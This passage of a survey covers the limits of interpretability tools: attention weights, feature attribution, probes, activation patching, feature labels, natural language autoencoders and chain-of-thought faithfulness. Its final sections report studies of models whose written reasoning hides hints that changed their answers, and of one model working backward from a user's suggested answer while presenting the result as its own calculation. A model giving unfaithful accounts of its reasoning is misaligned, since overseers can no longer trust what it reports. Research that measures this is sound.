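Researchers had a similar argument about models that process text. Many of these models have an attention layer, which gives each word a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the model bases its answer on a weighted average of the words' internal representations. It was natural to highlight the words with the largest weights and treat them as responsible for the answer.

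Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show which words matter to recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. The weights agreed only weakly with two other measures of a word's importance, gradients and the effect of deleting the word. Jain and Wallace also looked for different weights that would give the same prediction, and they usually found some. For one negative film review, the model's attention was mostly on "waste", but moving it to "was" left the prediction unchanged. They argued that both words can't be responsible for the prediction.

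Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but disputed the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had put the new weights in by hand, separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce them. Even if other weights could have led to the same answer, attention may still be *an* explanation without being the only one.

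Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the models needed their attention weights. Giving every word the same weight barely affected accuracy on several of the tasks, so the fact that changing the weights doesn't change the answer means little on those tasks. Accuracy did fall on a task of recognizing diabetes from hospital notes. They then managed to train complete models to imitate the originals' predictions while attending to different words, but these models' weights differed less from the original weights than the ones Jain and Wallace had put in by hand.

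The last test in "Attention is not not Explanation" gave a model's attention weights to a much simpler model that looked at each word separately. On film reviews, the simpler model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an imitator, which was trained to give the same answers as the original model using different attention weights. A perfect score is 1. The paper takes this as a sign that the original weights are meaningful. Because the simpler model was learning to predict the correct label, the test shows that attention finds words that are good evidence for the label, but not that those words caused the original model's answer. A person's highlights might also pass the test.

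### Agreement with people and the effect of deletion

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, measured the two relations separately. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support the correct answer. One grade is the overlap between a method's highlights and these passages. The other two come from running the model on altered texts. If $m(x)$ is the probability of the model's original answer and $r$ is the highlighted text, then

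$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \text{ without } r) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r \text{ alone})$$

Removing text that the model relied on should lower the probability a lot, and keeping only that text should lower it very little.

The table compares attention, gradients and LIME on two of the datasets. LIME removes many random sets of words and fits a simple formula to the results, much as ContextCite does with sentences. Comprehensiveness measures the effect of deletion, averaged over deletions of between 1% and 50% of the words.

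| Method | Film reviews: overlap with people | Film reviews: effect of deletion | Reading questions: overlap with people | Reading questions: effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Gradient | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| LIME | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Random | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

Attention agreed best with people on five of the seven datasets, but it did worst of the three methods on the deletion test on all seven. On the reading questions, deleting the words it ranked highest had hardly more effect than deleting random words. Someone choosing a method by how sensible its highlights looked would often have picked attention, which was the worst at finding what the model used. LIME's lead on the deletion test is less impressive because LIME itself produces its explanations by deleting words.

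Deletion has the same weakness as intervention on correlated features. A review with half its words missing is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's predicted probability may fall because the text is strange. Comparing with random deletions only partly helps, since the gaps fall in different places. DeYoung and colleagues also mention retraining the model for each fraction of features removed. This makes the shortened texts familiar, but the retrained model can learn to use whatever words remain, so the result is better evidence of which words carry information than of which ones the original model used.

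### What a score cannot tell

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are *complete* and *linear*, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

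The problem arises even in a model with one input. If the output is 0 at the baseline, $x = 0$, and 1 at the actual input, $x = 1$, a complete method has to give the input a score of 1. The score is the same whether the output rises steadily from 0 to 1, reaches 1 halfway and stays there, or climbs to 2 halfway and then falls back to 1. But if the input rose slightly above 1 and each trend continued, the output would go up in the first case, stay the same in the second and go down in the third. If the method is also linear, the same ambiguity arises in models with many inputs.

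The theorem shows that if the possible models are varied enough, as neural networks are, nobody can use these scores to tell how the model behaves near the actual input more reliably than by guessing. A positive score doesn't mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical study whose researchers concluded from Shapley values close to zero that rules for admitting patients to a trial had no effect on the survival results. Shapley values can also be close to zero because effects in opposite directions cancel.

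The theorem is a worst-case result, and someone who knows more about a model, for instance that it is linear, can avoid the problem. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, so the problem isn't limited to unusual models. Integrated gradients still correctly divides up the difference from the baseline, but that is often not what people want to know. If an applicant wants to know whether a higher income would get her the loan, the bank can enter a higher income and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test, repeated as often as necessary.

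### Features that the model wrote itself

Language models add a complication, because each word they write becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", but its meaning comes from "black". An attribution method can credit either, depending on how it is set up.

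Nguyen proposes that every attribution come with a "contract" that specifies five things: the quantity to explain (such as a probability), what stays fixed, which output is being explained, how the model generates text, and which features can receive credit. He uses the term *self-attribution fallacy* for letting the model's own words receive credit and then reading the result as if it were about the prompt. For example, if a model invents a fact in a summary and the scores are highest for the words just before it, the scores only show which words helped to predict the next one. They don't show that the source document played no part, though a developer might read them that way.

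In an experiment with 120 short factual questions, the model's own earlier words got 29% of the credit and the question got 25%. Most of the rest went to formatting. When Nguyen kept the model's words fixed and scored only the prompt, almost half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed. Switching from the probability of a word to its logarithm also changed the ranking, even though both always order the possible next words the same way.

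Keeping the model's earlier words fixed can hide the prompt's indirect effects, such as when the model works out someone's age from a birth year it has already written. Scoring the whole answer at once avoids this because it also counts the prompt's effect on the birth year.

Nguyen's rule for testing faithfulness is to change only the features that can receive credit, keep the rest fixed, and measure the quantity the scores were supposed to explain. For integrated gradients, deleting words in order of their scores had more effect than deleting them in random order for 91% of the words he tried to explain. When he instead started with the words hidden and revealed them in order, the scores beat random order for 78%. Yet the scores often failed to add up to the total that completeness requires, and in one test the typical gap was larger than that total. Whether scores add up is therefore a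 poor guide to whether they rank the features well.

Scoring each word separately can also miss words that affect the model's output only in combination. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a fact-checking case in which the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence. The match may affect the output, but separate word scores can't show this, so some newer methods score pairs of words or phrases instead.

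### From the model to the world

Scientists increasingly train a model on their data, find out which features it uses, and treat those features as a discovery about nature. This reverses the mistake people made with saliency maps, when they saw features that were relevant in the world and assumed that the model had used them.

Correlated features are one reason for caution, because chance in training may decide which of them a model uses. In the example with two sensors, a model that uses only the second would be exactly as accurate as one that uses only the first. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that if equally good models can rank two features in opposite orders, no method can rank every pair of features, describe each model correctly and give the same ranking after retraining. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging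 the scores of many models fixes the instability by reporting a tie, which is less misleading but doesn't show which feature, if either, affects the outcome in the world.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that the problem would remain even with a perfectly accurate model and a perfectly faithful explanation. Accuracy means the model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness means the explanation matches the model. Neither requires the model to reach its predictions the way nature produces the outcomes. Suppose a model forecasts storms well from barometer readings. It would be faithful to explain a storm forecast by a falling barometer, and a falling barometer is evidence that a storm is coming, but it doesn't cause the storm.

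Defenders of these methods can reply that accurate predictions are enough to justify beliefs about the world. Oh and Jin accept this only for the belief that the prediction is about right. They object to claims about mechanism, which are usually what scientists want. In their view, an explanation of a model can at most suggest how a phenomenon *might* work, and even that needs support from existing theory or other evidence. For example, if a gene strongly affects a reliable model's predictions about a drug, biologists have a candidate to test, perhaps by switching the gene off in living cells and giving the cells the drug.

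## Information found inside a model and information the model uses

In the example with two sensors, the second sensor's reading predicts the model's output perfectly but has no effect on it. Similarly, a model's activations may contain information that researchers can read accurately but that doesn't affect what the model does. For example, when a model answers a question about the moon, its activations may also encode that the user typed in capital letters. A classifier could detect this even if the model would have given the same answer to the question in lower case.

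### Training a probe

To train a probe, researchers run a model on many sentences and save its activations at each word. They label every word with the property they want to study, such as its part of speech, and train a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations. The model itself doesn't change. A linear probe, the simplest kind, scores each possible label with a weighted sum of the activations and picks the highest-scoring label.

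A probe can be accurate without having found any grammar in the activations. If they only identify the word, the probe can memorize that "dog" is usually a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared, and trained a second probe on these tags. A probe can learn random tags only by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. They tested two kinds of probe on ELMo, an early language model:

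| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were equally good at the real task, but the neural network also learned the random tags almost perfectly, so its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make words easier to tell apart.

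A control task can detect only the shortcut it was designed for. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the likely shortcut was a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so the control assigned random labels to positions rather than to words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that activations can't help a probe learn random labels. Even a perfectly selective probe would show only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

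### Removing what the probe found

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses a property by removing it. They trained a linear probe on the last layer of BERT, another early language model, and deleted the directions the probe relied on. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, this changes an activation $h$ to

$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w$$

A probe that reads along $w$ now gets zero for every word. But a newly trained probe can often find the same property along other directions, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the procedure until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They removed 22 directions for the ends of phrases and 264 for coarse parts of speech. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes the same point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

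They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. Deleting hundreds of directions could worsen the predictions regardless of what those directions encode, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's accuracy before any deletion was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions deleted | BERT's accuracy without the property | BERT's accuracy without random directions |
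|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could tell where phrases began and ended much better than chance, yet removing this information didn't hurt BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the information in earlier layers. Across the six properties, they found essentially no correlation between the probe's accuracy and the property's importance to BERT (about 0.09, p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase boundary result is enough to show that a probe can accurately detect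 a property without the model using it. This applies to any property, including whether a model is lying.

Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important to BERT, but their evidence for this is weaker. Deleting 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations did almost as much damage as deleting the directions that encode grammatical relations. The results also depend on the task. In this experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in most of BERT's training, deleting the directions that encode the ends of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.3%. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little when it guesses a word from context.

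### Copying a state from one run to another

*Activation patching* replaces a state instead of deleting it. Van Dort and Heuss used it to find out which components make a model cite a document. Suppose a model correctly names the capital of the state that contains Dallas (Austin) and of the state that contains Oakland (Sacramento). A patching experiment on these two questions has four steps:

1. Run the model on the Oakland question and save its activations.
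2. Run it on the Dallas question and measure how strongly it prefers "Austin" to "Sacramento".
3. Run the Dallas question again, but at one chosen layer and word, replace the activation with the one from the Oakland run.
4. Let the later layers finish the computation, and measure the preference again.

The usual measure is the difference between the two answers' *logits*, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. If the difference is 4 on the Dallas question, −4 on the Oakland question and 2 after the patch, the patch has moved the difference a quarter of the way from its Dallas value to its Oakland value.

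If the model now answers "Sacramento", the original activation was necessary for "Austin" in that run, because changing the activation changed the answer. The new activation was sufficient for "Sacramento" together with everything else in the Dallas run, but it might not be sufficient with another prompt.

Patching in only one direction can miss a cause, for example when components are redundant. Suppose two components carry the name of the state, and the model answers "Austin" if at least one of them carries "Texas". Replacing one "Texas" in the Dallas run changes nothing, so neither component seems necessary, but copying a single "Texas" into the Oakland run produces "Austin". If the answer required "Texas" from both components, replacing one in the Dallas run would change the answer, and copying one into the Oakland run would not produce "Austin".

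A backup component can take over when the main component is deleted, so deletion may not change the model's answer. Patching different information into the main component, such as "California", might still change the answer because the main component remains active and the backup doesn't take over. Deletion and patching can therefore give different results for the same component even when both experiments are done correctly.

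### A patch that works through an unused pathway

Researchers often patch a single direction within an activation, hoping to find exactly where the model stores a piece of information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) showed that such a patch can change the model's output as intended even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for Dallas prompts and −1 for Oakland prompts, but no later layer uses it. The second would affect the answer if it changed, but it is 0 for every real prompt. Another part of the model determines the answer. Copying the whole activation from an Oakland run into a Dallas run changes $(1, 0)$ to $(-1, 0)$, and the answer stays the same.

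Now patch only the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The Dallas activation has a component of $1/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, and the Oakland activation has $-1/\sqrt{2}$. Replacing one with the other gives

$$(1, 0) - \tfrac{2}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = (1,0) - (1,1) = (0, -1)$$

The second number is now −1, a value it never takes with a real prompt, so the answer changes. The information came from the first number, which the patch connected to the second. Makelov and colleagues call the first number *disconnected* and the second *dormant*.

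They demonstrated the illusion in a model that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Patching one direction in a layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching the entire layer raised it by 8%.

A patch that has more effect than replacing the whole state is a warning sign of an illusion, but not proof of one. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a direction Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also had a larger effect than replacing the whole state. Wu and colleagues have replied that the effects of dormant pathways can still be meaningful. These effects show something the model can do, but not how it produced its original answer.

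### What a feature's label describes

Probes and patches both start from a property that researchers have already chosen, while a *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need one specified in advance. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. The features have no labels, so researchers usually label one by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and having a language model describe what the texts have in common.

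A label written this way describes what turns the feature on, which may differ from what the feature does to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that was active mainly in sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it made the model more likely to write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

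Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored each feature's label in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote some sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and some that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first group activated the feature more. In the output test, they amplified the feature while the model containing it generated text, then did the same with two other features. A judge had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

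They compared the usual labels with two kinds based on outputs. For the first, they multiplied the feature's direction by the matrix that turns final activations into logits, and based the label on the words that scored highest. For the second, they amplified the feature and based the label on the words whose logits changed most. For features in Gemma 2 2B, the usual labels passed 49.2% of the output tests, against 56.5% and 54.9% for the two output-based kinds. The usual labels did better on the input test. For neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they passed 85.6% of the time, against 71.2% and 74% for the output-based kinds. Labels that combined both kinds of information did best overall.

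The usual labels contain some information about effects, since 49.2% is well above chance. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared input-based and output-based labels for 100 features by hand, choosing labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar in 41% of the pairs and had no clear relation in 13%. In the rest, one label was more general than the other or described a different aspect of the same feature.

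A harder test is whether labels help anyone predict what a model will do. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising behaviors from ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find what caused the behaviors. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

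Karvonen and colleagues then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversations and asked it to predict which edits would change the behavior. Giving it the labels of the most active features didn't improve its predictions. The score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, changed by at most 0.005 in either direction. The experiment tests the effect of changing the prompt rather than the feature itself, so a label could describe its feature correctly and still not help.

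### Putting activations into words

A *natural language autoencoder* describes an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives a single activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the squared error

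$$\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* gives the reason for this roundabout test: no one knows what an activation encodes, so no one can check a description directly.

The reconstruction error can be low even when the description is false or unreadable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept the descriptions readable by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalizing the verbalizer for drifting from that style. The final reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations, compared with zero for always guessing the average.

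The descriptions led to some real discoveries. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the model used it, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by editing them. When Opus 4.6 had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it", the description of its state before that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's state. About half the time, the model ended its line with "mouse" or "house". But when they replaced the state with the one reconstructed from the edited description, Opus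 4.6 behaved as it had without any intervention. Replacing the state did work on Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. The researchers suggest that the replacement may have failed on Opus because they used the wrong layer, because the plan is spread over several words, or because the reconstruction is too inaccurate.

A reconstruction of a model's activations can have low error and still lose the information the model uses. If an activation is $(10, 1)$ and later layers use only the second number, a reconstruction of $(10, 0)$ keeps 99% of the squared length but loses everything that affects the output. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports a similar problem in practice, where closely reproducing activations was not enough to reproduce a model's behavior.

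### A check the explanation cannot shape

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction is the wrong test for an explanation. They imagine a two-part description of a state inside a model. The first part, that the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", *identifies* the state and may be enough to reconstruct the activation. The second part, that the model is deciding to soften bad news, *characterizes* the state by describing what it does. Replacing the second part with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the reconstruction score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstructed activation.

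They therefore want a check that can prove the explanation wrong and that the verbalizer's training couldn't have adapted to. Their template is an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A map of its internal features suggested that the model first arrived at "Texas" and then at "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the swap would probably not have produced that answer.

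Šekrst and Geld ran no experiments, and their example assumes that the characterizing part adds nothing to the reconstruction. Their main evidence comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much this worsened the reconstruction. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text also worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject, not to whether it is true. The results were noisy, and because all the claims were about the text, they don't show what happens with claims about the model's reasoning.

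Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the idea more directly by using the reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions better matched an activation. This method identified the right description in all 320 comparisons where the other description came from a different conversation. When the two descriptions differed only in a single false claim, it was correct just 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), which could be chance or a modest ability. Denamganaï also counted the verbalizer's own descriptions as true, although they often contain false claims, and this may have made the task harder than it looks.

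Defenders can reply that researchers need not rely on reconstruction alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat descriptions as hypotheses, trust recurring themes more than details, and checked their case studies by other means. In one case, a system prompt rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the model's state, which made odd answers much more common. Šekrst and Geld accept that this result connects the state to the choice, but say it doesn't show whether the state is a belief about rewards or a representation of the instructions.

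They also object that other checks are missing where people most need them, such as when a model may be hiding a goal. This seems too strong, because they propose a test that doesn't require knowing the model's real goal: editing a claim and steering the model with the difference. This test can't settle what to call the state, but it can show whether the state affects behavior as the description implies.

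Other evidence shows that the descriptions contain information that is hard to get by asking the model. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group or native language, or the period when a book was written. For almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. They also reduced false claims in the descriptions by rewarding accuracy briefly at the end of training, whereas rewarding it throughout made the descriptions vague.

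Bazzani and Mossing had less success identifying causes. They gave Qwen a series of multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, then marked a wrong answer on the last one. Removing the mark showed whether it had caused Qwen's mistake. Early in training, descriptions of the activation at the mark became better at revealing whether it had, but neither further training nor an improved autoencoder helped. In the prediction test by Karvonen and colleagues, natural language autoencoders also gave no advantage. When an edit changed the behavior, the descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behavior, but they described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of cases.

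Better verbalizers may find more, but Karvonen and colleagues also consider that activations may not contain enough information about causes. An activation is the model's state at one point in the computation, and its effect depends on what the later layers do with it. In the two-number example, nothing in the activation $(1, 0)$ shows that the later layers ignore the first number. To learn this, someone would have to inspect those layers, or change the number and see whether the answer changes.

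## The reasons a model gives for its answers

People often explain a choice with sensible reasons that didn't influence it. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the far-right pair much more often than the far-left pair. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people in such cases judge what would plausibly have caused their choice rather than observing what did.

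In experiments on *choice blindness*, which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues began publishing in 2005, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then asked them to explain their choice, sometimes after secretly swapping the photographs. Most didn't notice the swap, and some praised details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Those details can't have been why they chose the other face.

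A map of the features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that the language model adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. But when researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is a valid argument for 95, but it isn't how the model reached it. The model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, and nothing in its training required the explanation to match its own method.

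That explanation came after the answer, so it can't have caused the answer. A *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, could have caused it, because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Many researchers also treat this text as a record of how the model reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treat it as a way to interpret the model.

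### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

One way to test this is to add something to the prompt that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, using biases such as example questions whose correct answer was always in the same position. The biases changed models' answers, but the reasoning didn't mention them. In 2025 Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They used six kinds of hint, including a note that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time.

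*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. Young then measured disclosure of the hint in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Separately, a program searched for keywords, and three other models voted on the cases where it found none.

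| Hint | Disclosed, according to the judge | Disclosed, according to keywords and votes |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favors this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

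The gap is probably large for the professor because a model can mention him and then argue for the answer on other grounds. A keyword search counts this as disclosure, while the judge may decide that the reasoning didn't depend on him.

According to the judge, overall disclosure ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in the 2025 study. Young's possible explanations are more explicit hints, a more lenient judge, and changes to the model. Readers therefore need the wording of the hints and the judge's instructions to interpret a disclosure rate.

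Users who see only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but final answers are also much shorter and leave out most of the reasoning.

Anthropic had reported that these tests no longer worked on its recent models because the models had mostly stopped using hints. A Redwood Research project, *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, found that all 30 models it tested still followed hints, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. All 30 also disclosed wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. This may be because a model can usually give a valid argument for a correct answer without mentioning the hint, whereas the hint may be the only support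 for a wrong answer.

Part of the gap came from the test. A correct hint counts only on questions that the model first got wrong, and the model may solve such a question on its second try without using the hint. The project asked these questions repeatedly without a hint and dropped the roughly 41% that the model ever got right, which reduced the gap to 19 points. The newest GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints but rarely disclosed them. However, OpenAI shows only a summary of their reasoning, which may have left the hints out.

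*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a model can leave out a hint without being unfaithful, since nobody should expect its computation to translate neatly into a step-by-step story. Any readable account has to leave things out, but these tests count only hints that seem to have changed the answer, and someone deciding whether to trust the answer would want to know about those.

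Models also leave out causes that nobody planted. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), researchers removed one object from a picture and measured how much the probabilities of a model's answers changed. The reasoning sometimes omitted an object whose removal had a large effect and mentioned one whose removal had little. Across eight models, explanations written after the answer matched these effects better than reasoning written before it. Reasoning written before the answer can affect it, but that doesn't make the reasoning more accurate about what else affected the answer.

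### Changing the reasoning itself

Hint tests show that something outside the reasoning affected the answer, but the reasoning may have affected it too. As *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out, Turpin's design observes the reasoning without intervening on it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) intervened on the reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer. In another test, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

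In one question, 30% of a population owns a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in the reasoning to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The edited sentence affected the answer, since the question still contained the 24% figure and 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

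The last two columns below show how much the answers depended on the reasoning, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or changed it. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Effect of cutting it short | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
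| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy science questions (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so reasoning can affect an answer without helping much. On the easy science questions, cutting the reasoning short changed almost no answers, because the model could already answer without it. Removal tests usually have this problem. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) acknowledges that its similar test shows whether the reasoning was *necessary*, not whether it influenced the answer. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models scored lower on most tasks, perhaps partly because they can answer more questions without writing out any reasoning.

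Two other tests examined whether the model's written reasoning helped for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy over having no reasoning, so extra computing time alone doesn't explain the benefit. Rewording it left performance about the same, so the model probably wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability of each answer after every step of a model's reasoning. A single step often fixed the model's answer well before the reasoning ended, and later steps left that answer's probability unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

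Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to read the final answer from the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On easy questions, the probes could read the answer long before a reader could tell it from the text. On hard science questions, the models' responses looked more like genuine reasoning. When the models backtracked or wrote that they had realized something, the probes' predictions nearly always shifted a lot in the same response, so these remarks don't seem to be just for show.

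Later steps in a model's reasoning may be checks even if they don't change the answer. If a model multiplies two numbers and then confirms the result by division, the answer stays the same. To find out whether the check matters, researchers would have to plant an error in the multiplication and see whether the model corrects it.

### Reasoning that starts from the answer

Even when reasoning affects the answer, it can misrepresent where its steps came from. Claude 3.5 Haiku can't calculate the cosine of 23,423 without a tool. In one test, it had to find this number and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out the result by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Its internal features showed that it had worked backward, dividing the suggested 4 by 5. (The true cosine is about 0.76.)

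When researchers suppressed the features for "4" or for dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the calculation changed to match. But when the model was finding the square root of 0.64, it correctly used the square root of 64 whatever the user suggested. Reading the two calculations would not reveal that the user's suggestion had influenced only the first.

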